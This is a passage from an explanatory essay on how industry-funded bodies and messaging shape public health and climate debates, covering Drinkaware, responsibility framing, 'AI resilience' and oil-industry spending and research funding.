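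The same research group later made the missing comparison, between the 2016 tweets of three industry-funded organisations, including Drinkaware, and those of three charities that took no industry money. The industry-funded organisations tweeted less about pricing, marketing, cancer and pregnancy, and more about drink driving, underage drinking and counting units. Independent alcohol charities campaign on policy, which could explain the difference on pricing and marketing but explains the difference on cancer less well. The researchers concluded that the purpose of industry-funded bodies is to protect the industry's reputation. Bartlett and McCambridge, who are otherwise sympathetic, think "function" would have been a safer word than "purpose", since tweets don't reveal intentions.

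### Drink Free Days

In September 2018 Drinkaware and Public Health England (PHE), then the government's public health agency, launched Drink Free Days, a campaign that encouraged middle-aged drinkers to take days off alcohol. Maani, van Schalkwyk and Petticrew (2024), in *The Perils of Partnership*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain 186 pages of correspondence between PHE's chief executive, Duncan Selbie, and the industry-funded bodies.

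The Portman Group had been writing to Selbie since at least 2016, when PHE was reviewing the evidence on alcohol prices, availability and marketing. It asked him to exclude from PHE's expert group anyone linked to the temperance movement or the Institute of Alcohol Studies, a research body. It also wanted reassurance that no member had campaigned for or against the policies under review. It promised to support PHE's work where it could, but wrote that "in return we expect the same level of public support". PHE published its review that December.

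In May 2018 Selbie agreed to a joint campaign with Drinkaware. PHE contributed its marketing platform and expertise but no cash, while Drinkaware brought what he called "significant moneys". They announced the campaign at Drinkaware's conference, and PHE doesn't appear to have consulted its alcohol advisers. Selbie told Drinkaware that public health organisations had urged him "in the strongest terms" to withdraw, but he refused. He also told the *British Medical Journal* that it was wrong to conflate Drinkaware with the alcohol industry. The emails show that he had also been meeting the Portman Group and had told it that he wanted a closer relationship with the industry.

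A week before the launch, Selbie raised the wording on cancer. The partners then agreed to commission a joint review of Drinkaware's website. Drinkaware insisted on proposing the review's scope, its timetable and who would commission it, and Selbie accepted. A PHE employee later suggested that Drinkaware link to PHE's evidence review from its homepage to help close down the criticisms of "these ivory tower professors".

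Drinkaware then measured what the partnership had done for its reputation. It surveyed more than 2,000 British adults in December 2018:

- 55% thought the partnership enhanced Drinkaware's reputation.
- 34% thought it made Drinkaware more credible.
- 32% said it made their opinion of Drinkaware more positive.

People may have answered generously because the survey asked them directly, but few cases offer even this much evidence that a partnership bought legitimacy. Specialists were harder to persuade. Of 25 people working in or with local government who were surveyed for *Local Government Stakeholder Perceptions of Legitimacy and Conflict of Interest*, 48% described Drinkaware as an industry body and 12% as an independent health charity.

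The Portman Group also used the campaign politically, citing Drink Free Days as an example of the industry's existing efforts to reduce harm when the Scottish government consulted on minimum unit pricing in 2022. The campaign had not promoted the official guideline of no more than 14 units a week, which the Portman Group had opposed. The emails don't show that anyone designed the campaign this way to benefit the industry, but they are only part of the organisations' correspondence.

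### Lessons for schools

van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the curriculum*, analysed teaching materials from three programmes. Drinkaware wrote one. Diageo, which makes Guinness and Smirnoff, sponsors another, a touring play called Smashed. The Alcohol Education Trust, a charity, produced the third, Talk About Alcohol. Between 21% and 40% of the trust's yearly income from 2017 to 2020 came from corporate partnerships.

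| Programme | Cancer | Harm to the fetus |
|---|---|---|
| Drinkaware | Missing from the primary school lesson on risks; listed as a long-term harm in the secondary one | Missing from the lessons on risks |
| Smashed | Missing from the British materials; only mouth and throat cancer in New Zealand's | Not reported |
| Talk About Alcohol | Only liver cancer in an online diagram of a male body; breast cancer in the teachers' manual, which blamed excessive drinking | Included |

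All three blamed underage drinking mainly on peer pressure and poor choices, much as the Tobacco Institute's booklets had done with smoking. They barely mentioned advertising. One Drinkaware lesson for secondary schools had a pupil pretend to be an adult at a party and fill a large wine glass, to show how easily people pour more than a standard measure. The researchers saw this as one of several lessons that made drinking seem normal, though it might also teach a pupil to drink less.

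Some of the omissions may be innocent. A teacher might reasonably leave cancer out of a lesson for nine-year-olds. The researchers also chose two of the programmes partly because earlier studies had criticised them. They didn't compare the programmes with materials free of industry money or test what pupils learned. But any secondary school lesson on the risks of alcohol should cover fetal harm, and Talk About Alcohol does, so industry funding doesn't always keep it out. Drinkaware withdrew its school materials after the study appeared.

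### Whether anyone drinks less

In its 2018 reply, Drinkaware reported more than 9 million website visitors a year and more than 400,000 downloads of an app for counting units, but these figures measure only reach. *Alcohol industry conflicts of interest* (Petticrew, van Schalkwyk and Knai, 2025) states without qualification that industry-funded health activities don't reduce drinking, but it cites earlier work and offers no new data. van Schalkwyk and colleagues looked for a formal evaluation of Drinkaware's school lessons and found none. So there is little evidence that these bodies reduce drinking, and not much direct evidence that they fail to.

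Drinkaware has since set a target that outsiders can check: two million fewer risky drinkers by 2030, as Lloyd (2026) reports in *Drinkaware launches five-year plan, targets 2m cut in 'risky drinkers'*. But higher taxes or changing fashions could also bring the number down. The cause of a decline was also disputed in 2016, when the Portman Group credited industry programmes with a long fall in underage drinking and was disappointed that PHE's chief executive had called the trends "coincidental".

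Researchers have much better evidence on price. Scotland introduced minimum unit pricing in 2018, and its official evaluation estimated that the policy cut deaths directly caused by alcohol by 13.4% and hospital admissions by 4.1%. In England the government committed to the policy in 2012, but by early 2013 the press was reporting that it would not go ahead, and one Conservative MP blamed industry lobbying. In the invented scooter case, minimum pricing corresponds to the speed limit and Drinkaware's advice to the helmets. It is unclear how much, if at all, Drinkaware's existence contributed to England's decision.

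Parliament still hears the industry's version. In February 2024 MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee began the alcohol part of an inquiry into preventing ill health by questioning the heads of Drinkaware and the Portman Group, a director of the British Beer and Pub Association, and the head of a charity for people harmed by alcohol before birth. The Commercial Determinants Research Group's *Analysing the alcohol industry's claims and use of evidence*, by academics from London and Edinburgh, notes that all four had links to the industry or had received its money, and that none declared this at the session.

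They also challenged specific claims:

- The Portman Group's chief executive called the Scottish evidence on the heaviest drinkers "inconclusive", without mentioning the fall in deaths.
- Drinkaware's chief executive put alcohol-related deaths at about 9,500 a year. That is roughly the number from conditions that only alcohol can cause. Counting alcohol's share of cancers, heart disease and other deaths gives 20,970 for England in 2021.

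The two death counts are easy to confuse, but the mistake is awkward for a charity whose purpose is to inform the public, because the lower figure leaves out cancer deaths.

### The Responsibility Deal and the dispute over labels

In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies made voluntary pledges on health. Drinks companies' pledges included putting health information on their labels. Government-funded evaluators later found that this text averaged about 8-point, while guidance for medicine leaflets suggests at least 9-point. The logos warning against drinking in pregnancy were about 5 mm across, half the recommended size for comparable warnings. The Portman Group accused the evaluators of having a "track record of campaigning". Charities that objected to the Deal's direction found it harder than the industry did to get access to policymakers,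 according to research cited by Maani and colleagues.

Companies had in effect kept the promise, but in text that many drinkers would struggle to read. A voluntary pledge needs a measurable standard, such as a minimum text size, before anyone can judge whether a firm has honoured it.

Alcohol labelling in Britain is still mostly voluntary. Hughes (2026) explains in *Will mandatory alcohol labels make a difference?* that the law requires only the volume, the strength and any allergens. The Portman Group's guidance adds the number of units, a pregnancy warning, the official drinking guidelines and a reference to Drinkaware, so the industry's charity is part of the industry's alternative to a legal rule.

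Two 2026 surveys gave very different impressions of how well this works. The Portman Group checked 500 products from major brands and found pregnancy warnings on 99%, units on 96% and the current guidelines on 89%. The Alcohol Health Alliance, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, audited over 530 products for *A Clear Way Forward* and found that one in five fell short of the Portman Group's minimum, only 7% carried any health warning, and 1% mentioned cancer.

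The surveys' results are closer than they seem. By the Portman Group's own figures, between 11% and 16% of products lacked at least one of those three items, depending on how much the gaps overlapped. That is close to one in five, and the Portman Group had picked major brands. The larger disagreement is over what a label should include, since a brewer can follow the voluntary guidance without mentioning cancer.

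Some in the drinks trade suspect that campaigners for cancer warnings have another purpose, and Bruce-Gardyne (2026), in *Alcohol cancer labels*, asks whether they want to inform drinkers or scare them into drinking less. A label reading "alcohol causes cancer" leaves out the size of the risk, which a moderate drinker could easily overestimate. But that is an argument for more precise wording, which companies that object to a blunt warning could propose. Hughes reports that labels can improve awareness and may influence behaviour, though this evidence is more modest than the evidence for raising prices.

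Petticrew, van Schalkwyk and Knai want the government to take labelling away from the industry altogether and to promote the closure of bodies such as Drinkaware. The case for changing who controls labelling is strong, because an independent regulator could set the wording and check compliance without having sales to protect. The case for closing Drinkaware depends on what would replace it. Closure would deprive the industry of some legitimacy, but it would also deprive the public of a widely used source of advice, some of it accurate.

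The industry doesn't always get the policies it wants. In October 2026 the British government announced that alcohol duty would rise with inflation, despite calls for a freeze, and Wales raised its minimum price to 65p a unit, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *October 2026* (2026). The government's ten-year health plan also promises new labelling standards, but the legal requirements hadn't changed by August 2026. Ireland has gone further by planning compulsory health labels, but *People in Ireland deserve the facts about alcohol* (2026), a letter to the editor of The Irish Times that November, was still urging the health minister to introduce them in full.

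## Messages that make the user responsible

The school lessons that blamed underage drinking on peer pressure and poor choices are examples of *individual-responsibility framing*, which attributes a harm to users' choices and not to the product, its price or its marketing. Such a message can be entirely true. Suppose the invented scooter company puts up posters reading "Ride smart, wear a helmet". The advice is good, and some riders will follow it. But a voter who sees the posters every day may start to think of head injuries as the fault of careless riders and of a speed limit as a punishment for careful ones. This could weaken support for the limit without the company having to argue against it.

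The posters exploit a common mistake about blame. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) cites research in which people treat responsibility as a fixed total, so the more they assign to one cause, the less they assign to others. But if either a helmet or a slower scooter would have prevented a rider's injury, the city can prevent such injuries either way, and blaming the rider doesn't make the speed limit less effective.

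| Message | What it left out | Policy aimed at what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| "People start pollution. People can stop it." | Throwaway bottles and cans | Deposits on bottles |
| "Drink responsibly" | How much is low-risk, price, marketing | Minimum prices, limits on advertising |
| "Reduce your carbon footprint" | How much oil and gas companies sell | A carbon tax |
| "When the fun stops, stop" | How companies design and promote bets | Limits on stakes |

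### The litter campaign

Keep America Beautiful is an American anti-litter organisation. *Seeing Green*, by the historian Dunaway (2015), traces it to two packaging makers, the American Can Company and the Owens-Illinois Glass Company, which Coca-Cola and others later joined. The organisation's own *Key Milestones in Our History* describes a 1953 meeting of the Boy Scouts, garden clubs, highway departments and the packaging and drinks industries. In both accounts, companies that sold throwaway containers were involved from the start. The Ad Council, which produced the organisation's advertising, acknowledged that more and more products came in disposable packaging but named "individual thoughtlessness" as the main cause of litter.

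Around the first Earth Day in 1970, protesters began to blame packaging. Students at the University of Michigan dumped a huge pile of non-returnable bottles and cans at a soft drink plant, and the soft drink trade association warned bottlers to expect similar protests. The next year Keep America Beautiful released its most famous advert, in which an actor dressed as a Native American sheds a tear after someone throws litter from a car. A vice president of the advertising agency had told the Ad Council that the aim was to show that "polluters are people", whether in industry or on a picnic.

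Dunaway writes that the companies never publicised their involvement in Keep America Beautiful, so viewers assumed that it had no stake. If so, it was a *front group*, a body that appears independent while a firm founds, funds or directs it without making this plain. According to EBSCO's *Keep America Beautiful Is Founded*, the conservation groups the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society left its advisory board after some of Keep America Beautiful's leaders opposed laws requiring deposits on bottles.

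Packaging rules can reduce litter much more than appeals to the public. Chater and Loewenstein report that after San Jose, in California, banned plastic bags, the number in its storm drains fell by 89%. In Copenhagen, researchers cut littering by 46% by painting footprints that led to bins, but Chater and Loewenstein could find only one other place that had copied the idea. After industry lobbying, ten American states have passed laws that stop towns from banning bags. Anti-litter work may still be worthwhile. Keep America Beautiful counted 731 local affiliates in 2026, and a volunteer who clears a riverbank removes the rubbish whatever the sponsors' views on deposits.

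### What "drink responsibly" means

*What does the alcohol industry mean by 'responsible drinking'?* (Maani-Hessari, 2017) compares two years of documents from two large alcohol companies and several social aspects organisations with documents from the World Health Organization, Public Health England and two charities. Almost nobody outside the industry and the bodies it funded used the term "responsible drinking". Those who used it didn't link it to an amount of alcohol, even in annual reports and on websites, where they had plenty of space. The health bodies usually wrote about "moderate" drinking, a term typically defined by national guidelines.

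The vagueness matters because drinkers have to decide for themselves what "responsible drinking" means. Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Calling time on responsible drinking*, cite research in which people took the phrase to mean staying in control and avoiding unwanted consequences. Someone who drinks 30 units a week, more than twice the official British guideline, but has never had a fight or a hangover can conclude that the advice is for other people. The World Health Organization objects to the term for a similar reason. *Labelling the debate*, an analysis of industry submissions on Ireland's planned health labels, quotes the WHO's advice to describe alcohol's cancer risk without qualifiers such as "responsible drinking".

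Vague messages can still help the sponsor. Maani-Hessari cites earlier research in which viewers interpreted responsible-drinking adverts in very different ways but came away thinking better of the company. Diageo was unusually direct about the politics in its annual report. It listed the risk that governments would restrict access to alcohol or raise taxes if the company failed to address concerns about drinking, and it proposed to reduce that risk by informing consumers on packaging, online and in training courses. In the terms of the gift inequality, Diageo expected the information to lower the chance of a rule. It may also have expected the information to lower harm, but the passages that Maani-Hessari quotes include no such calculation.

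### ExxonMobil and "demand"

Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, compared what the oil company told the public about climate change with what its staff told each other and other scientists. They analysed 180 documents:

- 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002
- 72 peer-reviewed papers from 1982 to 2014
- 76 *advertorials* (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) that the company ran in *The New York Times* from 1972 to 2009

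They used software to find the terms that one group of documents used much more than another, after allowing for length. The word "demand", for example, appears 40 times in the advertorials, which total 34,141 words, and 21 times in the internal documents, which total 69,802. That is 11.7 uses per 10,000 words against 3.0. The advertorials' share of the two rates is 11.7 / (11.7 + 3.0), or 80%, which the researchers call a frequency score of 0.8. A second statistic measures how unlikely the difference would be by chance. Their published counts give these rates per 10,000 words:

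| Term | Advertorials | Internal documents | Peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "demand" | 11.7 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| "consumers" | 6.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "fossil fuel" | 2.6 | 20.6 | 5.0 |

The advertorials attribute rising emissions to people's need for more energy. In 2007 the company offered readers "simple steps", such as using electricity wisely and checking their home's emissions online. Exxon's staff more often named fossil fuels as the source of emissions. In 1982 one of them acknowledged in a memo that burning fossil fuels, the company's main business, was increasing the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

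Some of the difference arises because advertisers and scientists write differently about everything. The internal documents include only those that became public, and they end in 2002, while the advertorials continue until 2009. The advertorials also used the plural "fossil fuels" more than three times as often as the papers did, for instance to tell readers that society had to rely on them. So the company did mention its product to the public, but more as the answer to people's needs than as the source of the problem. Supran and Oreskes accept that consumer demand is part of the cause.

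Oil companies have since used the argument in court. In 2018 Chevron's lawyer, defending five companies that California cities were suing for climate damages, said that "the way people are living their lives" drove emissions. The judge dismissed the case, asking whether it would be fair to ignore "our own responsibility" and blame the suppliers. He might well have held this view without the influence of advertorials, but the case shows that a lot of money can depend on who is blamed for emissions.

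### BP's carbon footprint calculator

BP promoted the personal *carbon footprint*, the emissions caused by one person's or household's activities, as part of its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign. William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel had created the broader "ecological footprint" in the early 1990s. Supran told WBUR's *How Big Oil helped push the idea of a carbon footprint* (2023) that BP seemingly coined the narrower phrase, or at least popularised it. In a 2004 advert reproduced in Beatie Wolfe's *What on earth is a carbon footprint?*, BP told readers that everybody has one, and invited them to calculate their household's and "see how we're reducing ours". Nearly 300,000 people completed the calculator that year, according to Chater and Loewenstein.

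Burning a 50-litre tank of petrol releases about 115 kg of carbon dioxide, which the calculator assigns to the driver. Supran and Oreskes write that until 2020 every major oil company disregarded or disavowed responsibility for emissions from customers' use of its products. A company could therefore shrink the footprint it counted as its own while selling more petrol.

It is less clear that BP set out to shift the blame. According to Clayton, in *Are You a Climate Culprit?*, the advertising agency Ogilvy & Mather came up with the calculator and pitched it to BP. A former account executive said the idea was to get people talking about how BP was confronting climate change, which no other oil company was doing, and that it felt "exciting and revolutionary". BP told Clayton it had no documents that could explain the decision. The executive's account suggests the company mainly wanted credit,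 but a campaign designed to win credit can still shift blame. Wackernagel was shocked at how BP had used his work to move itself "out of the target zone".

A calculator can still help people who want to cut their emissions. Clayton quotes the environmental scientist Sean Anderson, who advises users to spend at least twice as long supporting climate policies as they spend on the calculator.

### Whether the slogans change behaviour

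The slogan "When the fun stops, stop" appeared for years on British betting advertisements. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* reports that Newall and colleagues tested it in 2022 in three online experiments in which British gamblers could bet real money. In the first, 506 people were offered football bets. Those who saw the slogan took 41.3% of the bets they were offered, compared with 37.8% for those who didn't. The difference could be chance, but the margin of error runs from roughly 2 percentage points less betting to 12 points more, so the slogan is unlikely to have reduced betting by much.

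The second experiment used virtual roulette, and the only credible difference was that people who saw a yellow version of the slogan bet slightly more of their remaining money than people who saw no slogan. The third again found no credible difference. The sessions were short, so they can't show whether years of seeing the slogan lead some people to seek help. But like the cheapest tobacco campaigns, the slogan could show a bookmaker's concern with little risk to sales.

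### Whether changing individuals displaces changing rules

Chater and Loewenstein call the view that problems come from individuals the *i-frame*, and the view that they come from rules and institutions the *s-frame*. A reminder to save for retirement reflects the i-frame, and a law making employers pay into pensions reflects the s-frame. Chater and Loewenstein argue that companies promote the i-frame in public while lobbying hard over the rules, which they know have more effect. Behavioural scientists then help by designing *nudges*, small changes to how people encounter a choice, in the hope that these will be a cheap alternative to taxes and regulation. Chater and Loewenstein include themselves among these scientists.

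One main complaint about nudges is that they usually achieve little. Trials published in academic journals show an average effect of 8.7%, but DellaVigna and Linos found an average of only 1.4% across all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, that two large American nudge units had run. Selective publication explained about 70% of the gap.

Their other complaint is that nudges weaken support for stronger measures, for which they cite several experiments:

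- Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein told people about a green energy nudge, and support for a carbon tax fell. When people learned how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose.
- Werfel randomly assigned Japanese households to report what they had done to save energy. They became less supportive of a carbon tax, especially if they reported many actions.
- Maki and colleagues combined many studies of environmentally friendly behaviour and found that it slightly reduced support for policy.
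- Truelove and colleagues found mixed results for recycling policies.

The effect therefore seems real but small. Loewenstein co-wrote the experiment that best supports the argument. Malhotra's surveys found that voluntary programmes by companies also reduced support for strict rules, so any sign that somebody is already dealing with the problem may cause the crowding-out. Hagmann's result also suggests that telling people how much of the problem the small measure would leave unsolved could counter the effect.

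The article drew many replies from other researchers. One group agreed that the field had focused too much on individuals but pointed out that rules rarely change without pressure from large numbers of them. Others doubted that the fields that study institutions were in much better shape, since the way those fields had developed limited the reforms they could propose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, had answered an earlier version of the argument by noting that pension reforms in Britain and the United States combined both approaches. Chater and Loewenstein accept this, but think that requiring British employers to provide pensions mattered much more than the nudge of automatic enrolment.

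### Research on users instead of platforms

Companies can also affect which causes of online harm researchers study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that social media companies have moved research on this harm away from the design of their platforms and towards the behaviour of users.

Platforms can steer research toward users' behavior in two ways. One is *selective funding*, which means paying for honest research on questions whose answers suit the funder. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or facilitated studies of labels and other nudges that discourage people from sharing false posts. The other is control of data. Platforms have let researchers see some of what users post and share, but very little of what the recommendation software shows them, so even a researcher without money from any platform would find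 it easier to study users. In one current project, Meta is giving four research teams data about teenagers but has barred them from requesting the content the teenagers saw.

The evidence for the second route is stronger, because a study of recommendation software needs data that only the company has. Bak-Coleman and colleagues support the claim about funding with examples and comparisons to other industries. They don't compare the number of studies on users and on design before and after the funding arrived, so the size of the shift is unknown. Some of the user research is worthwhile, because people do choose to share false stories.

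### Whether "AI resilience" is such a frame

In 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, left research to run the "AI resilience" programme at the company's non-profit foundation, whose grants a later section covers. His *Resilience in the age of AI* compares AI to fire and electricity, which burned cities and electrocuted people until societies built layers of protection. He told Heath, "There is no way to align fire" (*OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, 2026). To *align* an AI system is to make it act as people intend. Heath thinks the word "resilience" implies that AI's advance is inevitable and that society has to withstand it.

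Zaremba's essay resembles the litter campaign because a company that makes a hazard is paying for a message about how everyone else should prepare for it. Fire, unlike an AI system, has no manufacturer that can decide not to sell it. The essay doesn't discuss whether developers should hold back a dangerous system, just as the litter adverts didn't discuss whether to sell throwaway bottles.

But the message differs from "drink responsibly" in important ways. It mostly addresses institutions, such as the people who detect outbreaks and secure power grids, so in Chater and Loewenstein's terms much of it belongs to the s-frame. One of the programme's four areas is the safety of AI models, and Zaremba calls for independent bodies to evaluate those models. His electrical example even supports regulating developers, because electricity became safe partly through insulated wires, circuit breakers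 and a national code.

The best argument for resilience is that no single developer can remove the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a model that somebody uses in a serious biological attack. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one developer shuts down, that chance falls only to 34%. If better detection and protective equipment stop half of the attacks, it falls to 23%, even if no developer changes anything. These defences would also help against natural outbreaks and against models that anyone can already download.

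The same arithmetic supports rules. A law that cut each developer's chance from 10% to 2% would lower the total to under 10%, or to about 5% with the defences as well. This gives critics who want developers not to build the hazard a good argument against relying on resilience alone, but not against funding it. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a developer shutting down might also slow the others by easing the race between them. It is not known whether talk of resilience reduces support for such a law, but researchers could test this the way Hagmann and colleagues tested the green energy nudge.

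### What the frame reveals about the funder

In alcohol advice, an emphasis on individual responsibility is a fairly good sign of industry funding. Maani-Hessari's comparison supports this, and *Food as harm reduction during a drinking session* also compared industry-funded advice with independent guidance and found the theme almost entirely in the industry-funded advice.

The origins of "responsible drinking" are disputed. Jones, Hall and Kypri (2017), in *Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?*, write that public health agencies and charities began the campaigns in the early 1970s and that the industry took them up later. Kypri has also co-written criticism of Drinkaware, so he had no obvious reason to favour the industry. But Movendi International, which campaigns against alcohol harm, reports that Petticrew and colleagues rejected this history and said the concept belonged exclusively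 to the industry. The comparison of recent documents can't settle who used the phrase first.

Outside the alcohol industry, messages that make the user responsible are much more common among organisations with nothing to sell. The Ad Council made "Only You Can Prevent Forest Fires" for the US Forest Service. Government agencies and campaigners made their own carbon calculators after BP did, and David Cameron set up Britain's nudge unit partly in the hope of avoiding regulation.

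A message's framing is good evidence of industry funding only if independent bodies rarely use the same framing. Suppose half the messages on a topic come from industry-funded bodies, and 90% of those blame the user, while only 5% of independent messages do. A message that blames the user then has a 95% chance of being industry-funded. If 45% of independent messages also blame the user, the chance falls to 67%, not much above the 50% chance for any message on the topic.

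Readers can learn more about an organisation from what it leaves out of all its work than from any single slogan. A health agency may tell people to drink less on one page and recommend higher alcohol taxes on another. A viewer in 1971 couldn't have worked out who had paid for the advert from the crying actor alone, but might have guessed after hearing leaders of the organisation behind it oppose bottle deposits.

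## Oil and gas money for climate projects and university research

Oil companies spend far more on climate projects and universities than ExxonMobil spent on its advertorials about consumer demand. Critics think the projects are too small to change the business but still earn the companies credit for changing. They also think the research, even when honest, mostly covers questions that suit the companies paying for it.

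### A small share of a large budget

Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared what the four companies said, promised and spent between 2009 and 2020. The companies' products account for more than 10% of the world's carbon emissions since 1965. The researchers collected three kinds of evidence:

- *Words.* They counted 39 terms about climate and clean energy in the companies' annual reports, allowing for length.
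- *Pledges and actions.* They scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosure and 11 for actions. A company got +1 for advancing a commitment, −1 for contradicting it and 0 if they found no evidence.
- *Money.* They gathered figures on production, earnings and capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as wells and wind farms.

BP used words about "transition" 50 times in 2009 and 418 times in 2020. Pledges also increased, especially at BP and Shell after 2016, but in most years actions lagged well behind. Chevron's and ExxonMobil's yearly scores for action never rose above zero. The scoring was sometimes generous, since a company earned a point for action by joining an industry climate initiative.

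From 2010 to September 2018, BP put just over 2% of its capital spending into low-carbon energy and Shell 1.33%. The two American companies spent 0.22% and 0.23%. These figures come from outside analysts, because none of the companies published its clean energy spending consistently. BP had the most renewable generating capacity of the four, about as much as two large gas-fired power plants.

A rough test of how much a firm is changing is the ratio of its spending on reducing a harm to its spending on its core business. Judge Kessler's figures for Philip Morris, $110 million against $7.1 billion, give a ratio of 1.5%. For an oil company, capital spending is a good basis for comparison because it shows where managers expect to make money in ten or twenty years. A company can write "transition" 418 times at almost no cost, but to leave oil it has to invest in other businesses.

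The ratio is easy to misuse. If a company makes $400 million of clean investment, that is 2% of its $20 billion capital spending but 0.2% of its $200 billion sales, so the figure depends on which total a critic picks. The ratio also measures effort, not results, so a cheap repair that stops a huge leak looks trivial. A low ratio isn't misconduct in itself, and it counts against a company mainly when the company claims to be changing. An oil company may not be especially good at solar power, and its shareholders can invest their dividends in a company that is.

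BP and Shell did claim that, and then missed or abandoned several of their targets. Li and colleagues recorded the first two outcomes below, and the companies announced the others between 2023 and 2025.

| Pledge | What happened |
|---|---|
| BP, 2019: shift investment away from oil and gas | Added 58,000 km² of new exploration acreage the same year |
| Shell: invest $1–2 billion a year in renewables, 2018–2020 | Published a figure only for 2020, which was $0.9 billion |
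| BP, 2020: invest $3–4 billion a year in low-carbon energy by 2025, and $5 billion by 2030 | Cut the plan to $1.5–2 billion a year in February 2025 |
| BP, 2020: produce 40% less oil and gas by 2030 | Reduced the cut to 25% in 2023 and dropped it in 2025 |
| Shell, 2021: lower emissions per unit of energy sold by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 | Loosened the 2030 target to 15–20% and dropped the 2035 one in 2024 |

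Even BP's reduced plan of $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year is roughly 10% to 15% of its total capital spending of $13 billion to $15 billion, a much larger share than in the 2010s. BP has changed more than its critics in 2018 might have expected, but much less than it promised in 2020.

### The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative

The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), the industry group that earned companies a point, dates from 2014. Its 12 members, including ExxonMobil, Shell, Saudi Aramco and China's CNPC, produce about a quarter of the world's oil and gas. BP and Shell joined in 2015, and Chevron and ExxonMobil in 2018.

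According to OGCI's *Staying the course* (2026), the members invested $30 billion in low-carbon projects in 2024 and $125 billion since 2017. At 42.2 million barrels a day (counting gas as its equivalent in oil), the 2024 investment comes to about $2 a barrel, in a year when oil sold for around $80. The members' broad definition of "low-carbon" covers wind and solar power, but also hydrogen made from natural gas and "carbon-efficient energy management". One member, Brazil's Petrobras, plans to put 15% of its five-year investment budget into low-carbon projects.

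The members invest that money individually. Their joint fund, which OGCI launched in 2016 with $1 billion, is much smaller. Over ten years, $1 billion would be less than one cent a barrel. Oilfield Technology's *TotalEnergies commits US$100 million to Climate Investment* (2025) reports that the fund had put hundreds of millions of dollars into 46 investments, many in technology for finding and stopping methane leaks.

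Methane, the main component of natural gas, warms the planet at least 28 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Between 2017 and 2024 the members cut methane emissions from their oil and gas fields by 63%, to 0.73 million tonnes a year. The reduction of about 1.2 million tonnes a year is equivalent to about 35 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Their losses now equal 0.12% of the gas they sell, compared with about 1% for the industry as a whole. They cut routine flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at the well, by 72% from its 2018 level.

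The accounting firm EY checked the data, although one member couldn't supply a full set and OGCI filled the gaps with estimates based on 2022. The figures cover fields that the members operate, so they would also improve if a company sold a leaky field to a non-member. But the reduction is large, and it would be hard to call this work safety-washing. The companies also have a commercial reason to do it, since they can sell the gas they don't leak.

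The larger limit is that OGCI members' net-zero targets cover only their own operations, not the burning of the fuel they sell. Their oil and gas fields alone emitted 304 million tonnes in 2024. Burning a barrel of oil or the equivalent in gas releases very roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning a year of the members' output would emit about 6 billion tonnes, or 20 times as much. Cutting the fields' emissions to zero would leave about 95% of the combined total.

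OGCI also helped extend its methane and flaring goals to a wider group of companies through a 2023 charter. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, and its partners assessed the 116 largest oil and gas companies against 25 measures of progress. The IEA's *Pledges to Progress 2025* (2025) notes that global methane and flaring emissions are still rising.

### How honest research can give a slanted picture

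Selective funding can bias a body of research even when every researcher is honest. Suppose five researchers estimate how much natural gas leaks on its way to customers, and they arrive at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each publishes one paper, so the average is 3%. A gas company then pays for extra staff for the two researchers with the lowest estimates, who publish four papers each instead of one. The average of the 11 papers is now 2.2%, although nobody has altered a number or hidden a result.

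A funder can have the same effect by choosing which questions get studied. Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal when it burns, and solar panels emit less than gas. If a company pays for ten papers comparing gas with coal and nobody pays for a comparison with solar, a minister's adviser will read ten sound papers in favour of gas.

*Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) reviews 35 publications on the industry's ties to universities in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. In one of them, the anthropologist Gustafson sorted 82 publications from oil-funded energy centres at Rice University and Oxford by subject. Seventy-four dealt with financial markets, geopolitical disputes and security, and five with renewable energy.

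The review's clearest case concerns law. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages. While appealing, Exxon paid a Harvard law professor to write about why such awards are inappropriate. The legal scholar Barday found that corporate-funded law articles argued against punitive damages, while articles with university or government funding overwhelmingly defended them. Courts at every level cited the Exxon-funded articles, and Exxon's lawyers cited them without mentioning the funding. In 2008 the US Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million but noted that it would not rely on research that Exxon had partly funded, so disclosure can affect how judges, at least, treat such research.

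The review also documents company control over research results, which is different from selective funding. In Alberta, emails released under a freedom-of-information request showed that the coal company TransAlta was heavily involved in assigning, reviewing and publicising a professor's research. He reported that coal plants did not harm local residents' health, contrary to earlier studies, and the company used the work to lobby against phasing out coal. A university can prohibit that kind of contract, but it can't easily stop a company from funding honest researchers whose work it likes.

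### What university energy centres write about gas

Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, tried to measure the slant. They studied 26 centres in the US, Britain and Canada, including those at Columbia, MIT and Stanford, which had received particularly large donations from the oil and gas industry. They took 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned an energy source and scored each from −1 to +1 with VADER, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms.

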